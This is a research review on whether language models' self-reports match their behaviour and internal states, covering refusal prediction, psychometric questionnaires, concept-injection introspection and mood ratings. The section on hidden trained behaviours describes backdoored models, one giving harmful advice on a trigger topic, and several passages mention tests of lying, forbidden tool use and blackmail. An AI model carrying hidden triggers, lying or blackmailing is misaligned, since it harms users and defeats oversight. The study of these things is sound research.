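Whether Llama or GPT-5.2 predicts its own refusals better depends on the measure. Gondil reports a d' of 3.29 for Llama and 2.40 for GPT-5.2, so Llama seems to separate the requests it refuses from the others more clearly. But Llama leaned strongly towards predicting refusal, with a criterion of −0.86, and it wrongly expected to refuse 31% of the requests it consistently answered. GPT-5.2's criterion was closer to neutral, at +0.18. As a result, GPT-5.2's predictions were right 88.9% of the time, compared with 80.0% for Llama.

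Even the higher d' for Llama is doubtful. Its accuracy on the two groups of clear requests implies a d' of about 2.8, and adding borderline requests should lower that figure, yet the reported d' is 3.29. The same calculation gives about 3.5 for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 seems to be better on clear requests by d' as well as by accuracy. Its overall d' is low because d' corrects for response bias but not for the mix of items, and a quarter of its requests were borderline, compared with 18 of 300 for Llama.

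Changing the definition of a refusal can reverse the ranking of models by accuracy. GPT-5.2 often refuses part of a request and helps with the rest, while Llama usually either refuses or helps with the whole request. When Gondil rescored the same predictions and replies, counting only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, from 80.0% to 79.7%. The question was only "Will you refuse to answer this request?", so GPT-5.2 wasn't told whether a partial refusal would count.

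### Broad traits and specific behaviours

Many questionnaires ask about broad traits, such as how cautious someone is, rather than specific acts, such as refusing a request. Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A stated intention to do a particular thing is a better predictor, correlating with doing it at about 0.47.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared broad and task-specific questionnaires in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B. The broad questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The task-specific one used statements about a particular task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

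The models then did four tasks. In the card game, they decided how many cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties. In a conformity test, they answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree and answered again. In an honesty test, they rated their confidence in a factual answer twice, and a word-sorting test measured stereotyped associations. Each model did each task under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. These were run with two opposing versions of the specific questionnaire, for a total of 54 runs. For example, one version was about judging independently and the other about deferring when unsure. A positive correlation means that a model acted more in line with a policy in the runs where it endorsed that policy more strongly.

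When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on three of the four tasks. The most predictive Big Five traits correlated with behaviour on those tasks at only +0.06 to +0.07, which could be chance.

The experiment shows that the specific questions predict something, but it probably exaggerates how much better they are than the Big Five questionnaire. The Big Five questionnaire had no opposing versions, and a model's personality scores have little reason to change with the temperature or the random seed. If neither the scores nor the behaviour vary much, they can't correlate strongly.

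### Questions in the same conversation

When a model answers a questionnaire and then does a task in the same conversation, its answers can influence how it does the task. To remove this influence, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

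| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Giving way to another opinion | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in the card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

The correlation for giving way to pressure disappeared because the questionnaire changed the behaviour. Several models almost never gave way when the questionnaire came first in the same conversation, but did so 75% to 100% of the time without it. Their answers accurately described what they would do next in that conversation, but not what they usually do. A researcher who tested them only in that setting would have concluded that these models resist pressure and accurately report doing so.

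When the tasks were combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving the other nine models a character to play made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of cases, but their behaviour still didn't match those reports.

The negative correlation for stereotypes needs a different explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it, but the scoring allows a simpler explanation. The researchers reverse the behaviour score for one version of the questionnaire, so that a high score always means acting on the policy described. Suppose a model's bias score is always 0.8, and it rates its intention to sort words without bias at 5 and its intention to follow its first impulse at 2. Its behaviour counts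 as −0.8 for the first policy and +0.8 for the second, which gives a perfect negative correlation although the behaviour never changed. The result may mean only that the models endorse fairness and remain biased, not that a stronger intention makes them more biased.

### Self-ratings and situations

Another way to test a questionnaire is to turn its statements into situations. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues did this for empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026). They reworded 155 statements as advice, such as a recommendation to try to see someone's side when upset with them. They then used this advice to generate 2,262 situational judgment tests, in which a user describes a dilemma and asks what to do. In one, the user has five minutes left to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings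 or work schedule.

The researchers asked 25 models how much they agreed with the statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, and sampled 20 free-text replies to each dilemma. For the comparison, they kept only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed, since a model may sensibly depart from its general tendency when one option is plainly wrong. Every model rated its impulsiveness below the middle of the scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The ratings also often didn't show which models were more impulsive.

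The second finding is stronger evidence than the first. A rating of 4 out of 7 doesn't correspond to choosing the impulsive option in 50% of dilemmas, because that percentage depends on how tempting the writer made the option. Ranking the models avoids this problem. Erratic behaviour can't explain the mismatch, because a model's replies usually agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, even on dilemmas that divided the human raters evenly.

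*Measure what Matters* (2025) reports a weak correlation, 0.25 to 0.35, between models' self-ratings and their scores for the same traits on situational tests. The situational tests predicted the models' benchmark results better than the self-ratings did. The scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variation in the models' choices, which limits how well any single trait score could predict them.

General statements evidently do not produce accurate self-ratings even when they are written for language models rather than humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses 300 statements about things that language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Self-ratings correlated with human ratings of the models' replies at only 0.09 on average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though with 25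 models the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.7.

To rate its verbosity correctly relative to 24 other models, a model also has to know how long their replies are, which the refusal study didn't require. It could predict exactly which of its own replies will be long and still pick the wrong number on a seven-point scale. However, Kocielnik and colleagues found that differences between models' self-reports tracked differences in their behaviour, so the evidence on such comparisons is mixed.

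### Behaviours learned in training

Some behaviours appear only under narrow conditions. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained or obtained versions of Qwen3-14B with seven such behaviours. One version replies in French when the prompt contains a particular code, and another gives harmful advice when the conversation touches on the sea. When asked in general terms whether anything about them is unusual, such models tend to describe themselves as ordinary helpful assistants.

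Kutsyk and Zieliński compared two reporting adapters, small add-ons trained to make a model describe its behaviour in free text. Other researchers had trained the older adapter once, on many models with known behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a new adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its behaviour. They computed the difference between the model's activations on that data and on neutral text, then trained the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model describes itself.

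Success depended on the behaviour in ways that would be hard to guess. The older adapter scored 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into English replies and 0.00 on one that switches to French entirely. Across the seven behaviours and a control with no hidden behaviour, the older adapter averaged 0.39 and the new adapter 0.66. A question counts as a success if any of five replies is right, so replies that each had an independent 20% chance of being right would score 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. 59% of all replies with the older adapter, and 29% with the new one, confidently described a behaviour that the model didn't have.

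The new adapter does more than repeat its training data. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method to earlier stages of the French-switching model, it scored at most 0.08 until the model had largely learned the behaviour, and above 0.50 afterwards. But an adapter built from a model's activations and training data is a tool for extracting information, so its success doesn't mean that the unaltered model could have reported the behaviour if asked the right question.

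### Does the best format depend on the item?

The best evidence that changing the format helps more with some kinds of item than with others comes from Blandfort and Pawar. When the models could see the exact items, asking for rates worked better for exam questions, while paired comparisons worked better for lying and for forbidden tools.

Part of that pattern depends on the type of correlation. The usual correlation is higher when predictions are proportional to the measured rates, which puts comparisons at a disadvantage because they only produce an order. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the analysis with rank correlation, which uses only the order. The table shows how far comparisons were ahead of rates in each analysis.

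| Behaviour, with exact items | Lead of comparisons, usual correlation | Lead of comparisons, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting something it doesn't believe | +0.27 | +0.26 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.26 | +0.18 |
| Dropping a correct answer when a user objects | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −0.34 | −0.11 |

The lead for lying and forbidden tools remains, while the deficit on exam questions shrinks by two thirds. But only nine situations involved lying and ten involved forbidden tools, and the researchers didn't test the interaction itself.

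The accuracy of self-predictions may depend more on the length of the task than on its subject, since long interactions are hard to forecast. With exact items, the average correlation between predicted rates and behaviour was +0.31 for the five tests with short exchanges and +0.14 for the four in which the model uses tools or acts as an agent. For blackmail and similar acts, watching the model in invented scenarios predicted its behaviour far better than asking it in any format, with a correlation of +0.56. The same method failed on the exam where wrong answers earn more points, with a correlation of −0.15.

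The accuracy of a self-prediction can depend on what the question asks for as well as the form of the answer. According to Lindsey, earlier research found that models such as GPT-4 could predict their own outputs fairly well, but were barely better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares how well models' answers to questions about confidence, ability and effort predict whether they will succeed at a task. The most informative question varied with the type of task, without a clear pattern, though questions about confidence or ability worked better than questions about effort for fact retrieval. Success was also easier to predict on some types of task than on others, after allowing for difficulty.

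Ackerman converted factual questions into the format of reasoning questions and vice versa. This is still the cleanest attempt to vary item and format separately, but it concerns correctness rather than behaviour. Nobody seems to have done the same for refusals. Gondil asked only for a yes or no with a confidence rating, so a model could not directly report that it would refuse one phrasing in three. Asking for a numeric rate would allow this, and should help most on boundary requests, because on clear ones "no" and "0%" are the same prediction.

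## Does wording change what models report about their own processing?

Researchers also ask models what influenced an answer, or what is happening inside them while they answer. The wording can determine whether such a question is about the model or only about the prompt.

### What could bias an answer and what did

Abdi (2026), in *The Self-Report Inversion*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate thirty quantities, such as the population of Senegal. Each prompt included a misleading number, roughly three times the true value or a third of it. For Senegal, which has about 18 million people, the prompt mentioned sources that put the figure at 54 million. The model also had to list, either before or after giving its estimate, anything in the prompt that could bias the estimate.

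Abdi expected the models to name the misleading number more often before they had committed to an answer, but they named it in 100% of trials when the list came first and in 99.4% when the estimate came first, even on questions where the number had no measurable effect. A number that is three times too high could bias an estimate, so naming it is correct whatever happened inside the model and isn't a failure of self-knowledge. Anyone who reads the prompt could give the same answer.

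Abdi then asked the models to list only what had actually changed their estimate. They named the number in 8.9% of trials when the list came first and in 5.0% when the estimate came first. Across both orders, they named it in 10 of the 24 trials where the estimate had moved at least 15% towards it (41.7%), and in 15 of the other 336 (4.5%). That gives a d' of about 1.5 and a criterion of +0.95, so the models partly distinguished the two kinds of trial but leaned strongly towards reporting no influence. Their answers to the "could" question did not distinguish the two kinds at all.

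The evidence for this is thin. Abdi published the study on a personal website, with AI models as reviewers, and tested only one kind of bias. The misleading number had a clear effect in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and question. In 7 of those 8, the model's typical answer repeated the number. A model, like an outside reader, can notice that its estimate matches a number in the prompt without knowing anything about its own processing. In the remaining combination, the model named the number in 3 of 6 trials.

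Replies to the second question were also marked more strictly, counting only if they stated that the number had changed the estimate. When Abdi had a sample of 60 of these replies marked by the original standard, between 42% and 79% counted, depending on the group. So the new wording changed what the models wrote, but much of the fall from 100% to 8.9% came from stricter marking. By the original standard, the models named the number more often when it had no effect than when it had one.

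### Asking a model about an injected concept

It is hard to know what influenced an estimate. Concept injection avoids this problem because the researchers cause the internal event themselves. Lindsey added the pattern of a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a new set of activations, so the researchers have to choose a layer for the injection and a strength, which is the number they multiply the pattern by before adding it.

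The injection has to be strong enough for the model to detect and weak enough for the model to keep writing sensibly. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of injections that the model reports. The best-performing models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected about 20% of injections.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of the prompt on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B.

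| What the prompt does | Result |
|---|---|
| Explains that half of the trials contain an injection and asks whether the model detects one | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
| Adds that the model may otherwise talk about any concept it likes | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
| Claims that only 20% of trials contain an injection and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
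| Rewards detection but penalises naming any concept | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
| Requires the fixed form "Detection: Yes/No" | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Describes injections as strong associations, on the tip of the tongue | Less detection, more false alarms |
| Doesn't mention injections and asks whether the model notices anything unusual | Less detection, more false alarms |

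The second and fourth prompts test whether a model claims a detection just to have an excuse to talk about the concept. Detection persisted under both, which counts against that explanation. Under the last two prompts, hits fell and false alarms rose. Discrimination therefore got worse, so a shift in the criterion can't fully explain the change.

The format of the conversation also affected Gemma's reports. When the researchers removed the usual chat formatting from the prompt or swapped the user and assistant roles, detection fell but there were still no false alarms. When they presented the exchange as a story, or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, the model began to give false alarms.

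### A default answer of "no"

The version of Gemma without chat training reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials and in about 40% of trials with a real one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. The chat version gave no false alarms but missed most injections, detecting only 10.8% at a low injection strength. Macar and colleagues suspected that training had taught it to deny having thoughts, so they removed the pattern of activations that drives its refusals. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%.

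Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the whole improvement could come from a change of criterion, with the model more willing to report a detection but no better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. A detection rate of 63.8% and a false alarm rate of 7.3% correspond to a d' of 1.81. A model with the same d' and a detection rate of 10.8% would have a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, or one in roughly 850 control trials, which most experiments would record as zero. This explanation fits the researchers' conclusion that models can detect more than they normally report.

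They also traced part of the mechanism. Some components of the network, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates components in earlier layers that suppress the gates. The chat version of Gemma has this circuit, but the version without chat training doesn't. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, training to imitate sample replies didn't produce useful detection. False alarms fell to almost zero only after a later stage of training, in which the model learned to prefer one reply to another.

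### Does the injection itself make a model say yes?

Control trials without an injection can't rule out that the injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested for this in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Averaged over injection strengths, detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50. Zero in 30 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

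The researchers first asked plain questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection rarely changed these answers, so it didn't create the kind of general yes/no bias that appears in other tests. It changed more answers when the questions copied the structure of the injection prompt. For example, the researchers told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. With a concept injected at one of the most favourable settings, Qwen said yes 29% of the time. They also asked in this way whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen said yes in 16.3% of its coherent replies with an injection, and always answered correctly without one.

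In the layers where the test worked best, Qwen answered yes more often to the question about an injected thought than to any of the control questions. The size of that difference is better evidence of detection than a false alarm rate of zero, because the control answers also reflect any effect the injection has on how readily the model says yes.

The researchers injected a concept into Qwen, showed it a transcript and asked whether someone had injected a thought into the model in it. Qwen had no evidence about that model, but in many other layers it said yes as often as it did about itself.

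Lederman and Mahowald once took the remaining gap between questions about Qwen itself and questions about another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its internal states. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that prompt length could explain the gap. The question about the other model came at the end of a long transcript, and when they put the question about Qwen into an equally long transcript, detection in the early layers fell to a similar level. When they used a short prompt about another model, false reports rose sharply, though they often remained below the rate for Qwen itself.

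Wording affected what the models named more than whether they detected anything. In the standard prompt, the model's earlier turn is "Ok." When the researchers replaced this with the injected concept, such as "Bread.", Qwen's detection rate rose by at most 11 percentage points and its rate of correct naming by up to 18. When it named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. A test that counts only correctly named concepts would miss many detections, while a yes/no test wouldn't show that the model can't identify the concept.

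### When the answer is "no" but the layers show "yes"

Researchers can use the logit lens to estimate what a model would answer if it had to stop at an earlier layer. The method converts the activations at that layer into probabilities for the next word. In trials where the models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials. It fell again in the last layers. The same injections lowered the ratio for plain questions, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

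Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a stricter procedure. They injected the concept while the model processed the first part of a prewritten conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model therefore had to rely on its stored activations and could not draw on any odd text it had written. When the model was given a plain, accurate description of the experiment, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Judged by sampled answers alone, the model would have seemed unable to detect the injection.

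They then added a document explaining how a language model could access its earlier internal states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. If the document had only biased the model toward "yes", both figures should have risen by similar amounts.

The researchers made 24 prompts by combining four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of added text. Accuracy here is the average of the probability that the model answers "yes" after an injection and the probability that it answers "no" without one, so chance is 50%.

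| Description of the experiment | Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate: we inject a concept into your activations | None | 50% |
| Accurate | How models could introspect | 70% |
| False: we retrained your weights to favour a concept | How models could introspect | 84% |
| Vague: does some concept seem particularly salient? | None | 68% |
| Vague | Meaningless filler | 84% |

The third row shows that a correct "yes" may mean little. The model agreed that it detected retraining, which had not taken place, and its answer still counts as a success. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the vague question. An injected concept may simply become prominent, and a model can report that without noticing the interference.

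The best wording for one model can be the worst for another. The document about introspection lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A researcher who tested both models with a single prompt could rank either one first, depending on whether the prompt included the document.

Models can fail to report changes to their internal activations, even in well-controlled tests. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with at most 15 billion parameters and compared their reports with those from sham trials, where nothing was altered. The reports distinguished the two kinds of trial no better than guessing (AUROC 0.5007). Yet in the two models tested most closely, a probe of the activations identified altered trials with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. After being trained to report such changes, one model answered correctly on all 200 test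 trials.

Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes/no answer in every trial that could be scored, so its answers could not distinguish trials in which its activations had been altered from sham trials (AUROC of exactly 0.5). But the model stated lower confidence in its answer when its activations had been altered, and this confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. A researcher who recorded only the yes/no answers would have missed this difference, though the lower confidence may just be a side effect of disrupting the model.

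These results don't contradict the positive ones, because Ferrara used smaller models and different interventions, such as rescaling existing activations instead of adding a meaningful concept. The models also had to answer in a rigid data format, and a rigid format had suppressed detection in Gemma. But prompting may not recover every hidden signal. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected pain states that changed a model's behaviour and could be learned by the model well enough to name without error. With one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls.

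### Detecting an injection or just something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel object that the standard test can't show what a model has detected. "Someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only that something is unusual will score as well as one that detects the alteration.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and started the prompt with a strange instruction, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every reply. When Gemma 3 27B's only options were to report an injected thought or nothing, it reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of trials with the strange instruction.

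That result alone could be due to wording, because when the only other option is "nothing", "an injected thought" is a reasonable description of an instruction to obsess about something. The researchers therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's replies to one of two wordings.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
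|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

With one wording, Llama could tell an injection from an ordinary trial, but it attributed the injection to a manipulated prompt almost as often as to an injected thought. With the other wording, it mostly answered "injected thought" and again failed to distinguish the two causes. Qwen3-32B passed the original two-option test with only one of the two wordings, and it failed the three-option test with that wording. Every model that reproduced Lindsey's result on the two-option test failed the three-option test.

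The bottom row suggests another explanation for part of the failure. The manipulation was visible in the prompt, so a model could have identified it by reading, without introspection. Llama did so in only 28% of trials, so it may have misunderstood or ignored the options. The test would be more convincing with models that reliably recognise a manipulated prompt.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they make only the weaker claim that a model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own states as such. They leave open whether the signal they found in the layers would distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt. The false description succeeded in their own experiment, which suggests that the written answers, at least, don't identify the kind of intervention.

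Singh and colleagues note that a model could monitor its own states and still not know whether a change came from the prompt or from a researcher. They add that a model could pass the three-option test by recognising a telltale sign of an injection, without representing its own states as such. The failures therefore don't prove that models lack introspection, but they make success with two options weak evidence for it. All the models tested were open, and nobody has reported results on the three-option test for the Claude models that Lindsey used.

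### Asking for a rating of an internal state

In concept injection, researchers create a state in a model and ask the model whether it is there. Researchers also ask models to rate states that arise in ordinary conversation, and Anthropic has models rate their own sentiment as part of its welfare assessments. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested whether such ratings measure the state a model was in before it was asked.

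The researchers used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9 and to reply with only the number. They asked separately about interest, focus and impulsivity, and deleted each question and answer before the conversation continued.

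For comparison, they trained probes on replies written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. The difference in average activations between the two sets of replies gave a direction for each state. A reply's probe score is its position along that direction. As a check, they shifted the models' activations along each direction and had another model judge the replies. The judge picked the reply with more of the intended state in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and state. The probes may still measure the mood a reply expresses rather than an independent inner state.

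Over the ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the ratings of the same states rose. Within a given turn, the probe score before the question correlated positively with the rating, at a statistically significant level, in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In those 13, it explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings (a correlation of about 0.14). The probe score at the start of the model's answer did so in 19 combinations, where it explained an average of 13.6% (a correlation of about 0.37).

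Asking the model for a rating also changed the probe scores. Martorell and Bianchi compared the score at the start of the model's answer with the score at the start of its next reply in the original conversation, where the user had continued normally. The rating question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question unrelated to feelings, about the length of the previous reply, shifted it just as much.

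By the time the model produced its number, the shift had largely erased the ranking of happier and less happy moments, along with most of the differences the researchers wanted to measure. A constant shift wouldn't have mattered much, since it would have preserved the ranking. Probe scores at the start of successive replies normally had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between the answer to the rating question and the next ordinary reply was only 0.12.

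The rating has some causal connection to the internal state. Pushing a model along the direction for a state changed its rating in the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. This meets the requirement in Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) that an internal state be causally connected to the model's report of it. But a report can meet that requirement and still measure the state poorly. The rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. A more sensitive test found that ratings were slightly more associated with the right probe than with the others.

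The ratings weren't very specific to the model either. Its ratings of itself were associated with its ratings of the user's state almost as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant", so a rating may reflect the mood of the whole conversation.

The association between the rating and the state before the question was no stronger in larger models. However, the largest model had only 27 billion parameters, and the researchers used one wording per state, tested compressed versions of the models and had them answer without reasoning first. The 13.6% figure may also overstate how closely the ratings reflect the state, because the probe read the same activations that the model was about to use to produce its rating. The probe could have detected the upcoming rating instead of the state.

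### What this means for other numbers

A numeric self-report describes, at best, the model's state when it answers. If researchers compare the report with an internal measure taken after the question, close agreement doesn't show that the report reflects the model's state before the question. According to Martorell and Bianchi, earlier comparisons of models' affective ratings with emotion probes used only measures taken after the question.

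If asking a model for a number disturbs the model, the problem is less serious when researchers can check the number against other evidence. Stated confidence can still be useful, because researchers can test whether answers given with higher confidence are more often correct. They can also compare a predicted refusal rate with refusals in conversations where nobody asked for a prediction. A happiness rating has no such outside check, so its value depends on evidence that it tracks the model's state before the question.

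Asking for a self-report can change the behaviour that the report is supposed to explain. In Abdi's first experiment, the misleading number moved estimates by an average of 10% when the prompt asked only for an estimate. When the prompt also asked for a list of what could bias the answer, the average shift was about 5% if the list came first and 3.5% if the estimate came first. The 3.5% figure is more surprising, because the model had read the request for a list but hadn't yet written anything about bias when it gave its estimate.

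## How can a test be designed so that its conclusion does not depend on the format?

A researcher can ask about the same items in several formats and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them, because no answer format is neutral. This works only if nothing but the format changes. In most of the comparisons above, the items, the information in the prompt or the scoring changed too.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can predict on which exam questions it will drop a correct answer when a user objects.

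### The procedure

1. State the claim and the result that would refute it. "The model knows when it gives way" is too vague to fail. A claim that could fail is that, in each of three formats, the model's reports separate the questions on which it gives way from the others with a d' of at least 0.5, and do so better than its answers about AI systems in general. One format with a d' clearly below 0.5 would refute it. The researcher also decides how large a difference between formats would matter, for example 5 percentage points of accuracy. Otherwise a small study that finds no difference could pass for evidence that the formats agree.

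2. Fix one behavioural ground truth and score every format against it. The researcher might run each dispute 20 times, in fresh conversations where nobody has asked for a prediction, because asking can change the behaviour. If the model's true rate on a question is 30%, there is about a 2% chance that it will give way in most of the 20 runs, compared with 16% for five runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that would give way in 30% of runs may never do so, and the borderline questions disappear from the data.

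3. Ask about the same items in at least three formats, such as yes/no, a rate out of 100 and a free-text description of what the model would do. (Asking it to write the actual reply would just repeat the behaviour.) Every format needs the same information about the item and the same room to reason. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends treating answer format and reasoning as separate factors in the design, since changing them may change what the test measures. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as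 the harmful share rose. A test of self-reports should therefore use both settings if the model has them.

4. Cross the formats with item classes, so that every class appears in every format. The example might use 200 questions about facts and 200 calculations. If the researcher asked for yes or no about the facts and for rates about the calculations, any difference could come from either. The classes have to be set before the test, or from separate runs, because chance affects which items look borderline.

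5. Randomise the order of the options and the wording. In half the runs the question can be whether the model would keep its answer, so that "yes" means the opposite. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends six to ten wordings and has two experts check that they ask the same thing. Repeating one wording is a poor substitute. In Kishore's simulated ratings of student texts, repeated ratings from one model with one prompt agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but a single rating had a reliability of only 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Five repeats raised that to 0.78, and four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. It is also worth running one format twice. Kaplan calls this a null test, and any difference it produces is noise.

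6. Record refusals, neutral answers and replies that can't be classified, separately for each format and item class. Suppose all 400 yes/no answers are readable and 80% of them are right. In free text, 60 replies are unclear and 289 of the other 340 are right. Free text scores 85% if the researcher drops the unclear replies and 72% if they count as wrong, so this one decision determines which format looks better.

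7. Report discrimination, response bias and calibration separately. AUROC needs some care here. A single yes or no per item gives it only one threshold to work with, so the same signal scores lower than it would as a finely graded number. The researcher can convert both scores to d', or ask the yes/no question in every wording and use the share of yes answers as a graded score. Bias may need more than one number too. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adapts validity scales from clinical questionnaires to models' reports about their own accuracy, and finds that over-reporting and under-reporting are largely independent response styles. A single average could hide both.

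8. Compare the reports with baseline predictors. Also ask the same question about AI systems in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did, but in every format. Suppose d' is 0.6 for yes/no questions about the model itself and 0.5 for yes/no questions about AI systems, while in free text the figures are 1.2 and 1.1. Free text doubles the score, but the advantage of asking about the model itself is 0.1 in both.

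9. Set the analysis before seeing the test data. The researcher can try out prompts on pilot items, then write down the statistical model, the exclusions and the limits, and run the test once. Three formats make three pairs, and with two item classes and three measures that gives 18 comparisons. If they were independent and no real differences existed, there would be a 60% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this across all the comparisons made between models, not just the ones a researcher chooses to report. The same correction works for formats.

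A model's answers may agree across all the formats because they rely on the same shortcut. In Kishore's simulation, the models' average rating correlated with human ratings at 0.88, but it also favored long texts. Kishore had built in this bias, and the agreement figures didn't reveal it. Similarly, a model could report in every format that it would give way on any question that looks difficult. Step 8 should therefore include a baseline rule that uses only visible features, such as topic and apparent difficulty.

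### A statistical model

The simplest model predicts whether a report is correct:

log-odds of a correct report = μ + format + class + format × class + item + wording

Here μ is the overall average, and the format and class terms are the average effects of each. The format × class interaction shows whether a format does better or worse on one class than those averages predict. Item and wording are random effects, so the statistical model treats them as samples from all the items and wordings the researcher could have used. Messing also treats items and prompt wordings as random effects.

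Suppose a model answers 90% of factual questions correctly in both yes/no and free-text formats, but its accuracy on calculations is 80% with yes/no and 65% with free text. In log-odds, switching from yes/no to free text makes no difference on factual questions and lowers accuracy on calculations by 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77, so the interaction is −0.77. The researcher should choose the scale in advance, because an interaction in percentage points can disappear in log-odds. For example, a fall from 95% to 90% is 5 points and a fall from 70% to 52.5% is 17.5 points, but both are about 0.75 in log-odds.

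This model still mixes up response bias and discrimination, since either can change accuracy. A second version avoids that by predicting the report itself. Let B be +½ for questions on which the model usually gives way and −½ for the others. Then

z(chance of reporting "I would give way") = a + aF + aC + aFC + (d + dF + dC + dFC) × B + item + wording

F stands for format, C for class and FC for their interaction. Without the item and wording terms, the sum in brackets equals z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate), which is d'. The sum of the a terms is the criterion c with its sign reversed.

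| Term | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| d | The model's reports separate the two kinds of question |
| dF | They do so better in one format than in another |
| dC | They do so better on one item class, whatever the format |
| dFC | The effect of format on discrimination depends on the item class |
| aF | A format makes the model readier to say that it gives way |
| aFC | A format has this effect more on one item class |

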